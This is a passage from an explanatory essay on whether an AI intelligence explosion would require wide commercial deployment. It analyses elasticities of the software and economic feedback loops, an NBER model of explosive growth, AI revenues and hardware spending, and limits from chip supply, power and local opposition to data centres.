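As before, a is the effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, b is their effect on AI capabilities, and c is the effect of greater capabilities on the rate of improvement. The other letters are also elasticities:

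- y is the effect of greater capabilities on output or revenue.
- t and d are the effects of more training compute and more data on capabilities.
- x and n are the effects of more compute for experiments, and for running AI researchers, on the rate of improvement.

The first term is the software loop, the second is spending on training compute and data, and the third is spending on research compute. Dividing by 1 − a converts an effect on the rate of improvement into its eventual effect on how good the algorithms are. If AI earned nothing, y would be zero and only the software loop would remain.

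Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.8 and c is 0.35. The software loop then has a strength of 0.28/0.4, or 0.7, so it slows down on its own. Now suppose that the company sells its AI and y is 0.2, t is 0.8, d is 0.2, and x and n add up to 0.3. The second term is 0.2 and the third is 0.12, which brings the total to 1.02, just enough for progress to accelerate. If c were 0.55 instead, the software loop would have a strength of 1.1 and would accelerate without any sales.

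The table shows both cases and how many times algorithmic efficiency would have to double before its growth rate doubled. These numbers are invented. The last column describes the long run, when hardware and data have had time to catch up with the software.

| | Software loop | Training compute and data | Research compute | Total | Doublings of efficiency before growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
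| Weak software loop, no sales | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Growth slows |
| Weak software loop, with sales | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.02 | About 180 |
| Strong software loop, no sales | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 25 |
| Strong software loop, with sales | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.42 | About 10 |

With the weak software loop, sales are necessary for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the acceleration is hardly noticeable. If Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill are right that software can improve by 13 factors of ten before reaching its physical limits, it would reach them after about 43 doublings, and growth would have barely changed by then. With the strong loop, the acceleration sustains itself without sales, but sales make it much quicker. Whether a factor is necessary therefore doesn't determine how much practical difference it makes.

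The condition also leaves out how long each loop takes. A company has to release a model, collect payments, order chips, wait for them and install them in a data centre with enough power. If that takes two years and a new model takes three months to train, the software loop runs eight times before the new revenue pays for any added computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower for similar reasons. An explosion that lasted only a few months would have to run almost entirely on hardware bought before it began.

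Nobody has yet estimated whether the real total is above 1. That would require measuring the five elasticities that the economic loops add, which Cunningham and colleagues leave for future work.

### A model of the whole economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For instance, better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip design. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

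According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, this condition depends on labour's share of the economy, the returns to research in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI can do in each sector. Given existing estimates of the first two, long-run growth doubles when AI does 8 per cent of the tasks in every sector and becomes explosive at 13 per cent.

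Automating 13 per cent of tasks would directly supply only a small part of the feedback. If labour accounts for 60 per cent of output, 1 per cent more AI workers doing those tasks would raise output by only about 0.08 per cent. The rest of the feedback has to come from ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings, and from better technology. Hardware research matters most, because its returns have historically fallen much less than those in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

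In the paper's simulation, having AI do all software research and only 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector is enough to produce a singularity, with infinite output, within six years. As Ord's objection to such curves implies, the infinity can only mean that growth becomes extremely fast before the model stops applying.

The simulation gives only limited support to the claim that an explosion requires wide deployment. Automating a twentieth of the work in most sectors is more than ordinary firms had managed by late 2026, but it isn't a large share of the world's work. Since hardware research is so much more powerful than ordinary production, much of the effect might come from the chip industry alone. A version with automation only in software and hardware research would be a better test. The simulation also models growth in the whole economy, so it doesn't show whether AI capabilities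 could have exploded earlier with no automation elsewhere.

The 13 per cent threshold and the six-year simulation both leave out bottlenecks. If tasks that only people can do hold back everything else, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research, growth trails off. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In that case 5 per cent would not remain enough, because the economic loop would need AI to keep spreading to new kinds of work as growth continued. That comes much closer to requiring wide deployment.

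They also warn that an economy just past the 13 per cent threshold might take many decades to reach the point where output becomes infinite. Growth would begin to feed on itself at the threshold, but its speed would depend on how far past it the economy goes.

### Whether an AI company needs customers

AI companies had very large revenues by 2026, though the latest figures are unaudited. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $20 billion a year in 2025, according to its finance chief in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). By late September 2026 it was near $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's was over $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). All of these figures scale up a recent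 period's sales to a full year, so they are not what the companies earned in twelve months.

Spending on hardware was larger still. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenues are less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also sell AI services and not all of their spending is on AI. But much of the money for AI hardware comes from sources other than OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers. Google and Meta, for example, can pay for data centres with advertising revenue.

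Investors are another source of money. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations, not on current revenue. They suggest that output in their economic model could stand for a company's budget, so that y measures how much extra money a more capable AI model brings in through sales or fundraising. The economic loop could then run for a while without any customers. A company would demonstrate its latest internal AI model to investors, spend their money on chips, and return with a better one.

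Investors usually pay in advance because they expect sales later. If a government permanently banned AI companies from selling anything, most private investors would probably leave, and only a government or a very rich owner would be likely to replace them. A delay of a year or two might make little difference. If the software loop were strong enough to cause an explosion within that time, investors would only have to wait until it happened.

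A large income doesn't require wide deployment either. If 30 million programmers each paid $200 a month, an AI company would earn $72 billion a year from one occupation. A product can also have many users but bring in little money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. They estimated that the chatbots' value to users was substantially greater than the companies' revenues. How much a company can spend on research therefore depends only loosely on how much of the world's work its AI does.

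If sales were suddenly banned, the company would keep its existing computers and could move those that had been serving customers over to research. Past revenue may have helped pay for them, so earlier deployment may have contributed to an explosion. But once the company owns the computers, the question is whether they are enough for an intelligence explosion without further sales.

### When existing hardware is not enough

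They might not be, if better algorithms are useful only on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training compute. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because the smaller number is still 100. Doubling T alone doubles capability, and doubling both multiplies it by four. In this model, a company with a fixed stock of hardware would soon stop making progress, even with millions of brilliant AI researchers.

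They don't claim that real AI works this way. Many past improvements, such as the transformer, did bring larger gains at larger scales, but this could be because researchers had ever more compute and looked for methods that would use it. With fixed hardware, they might have found different methods. If they could not have, a lasting acceleration would require more and more hardware, and someone would have to keep paying for it.

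Investors could not do that indefinitely. If the four companies' capital spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would reach about $12.6 trillion in 2031, or roughly a tenth of everything the world now produces. A few years later, spending could not keep growing at that rate unless the whole economy grew much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, who calls this problem running out of GDP. AI could solve it by making the economy much larger, but it would probably have to do a large share of the economy's work. This is a much better argument for wide deployment than the need for revenue this year or next, but it applies only if progress depends on years of growing investment in hardware.

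The supply of hardware also limits how much compute revenue can buy. One company can order more chips without much effect on their price, but if every AI company doubles its order and factories can't keep up, the price rises and each company gets fewer chips than it planned. Power stations and transmission lines also take time to build, and Cunningham and colleagues count power among the possible limits on compute. If chips or power were scarce, more revenue would help one company outbid the others but wouldn't give the industry as a whole much more compute.

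Local opposition also limits data centre construction. Communities in the United States forced developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and developers have cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. That is only about 12 per cent of what the four large companies intended to spend in 2026 alone, but cancellations could become more common as data centres spread and AI begins to affect people's jobs. Wide deployment might then bring in more money for hardware while making it harder to find sites for data centres.
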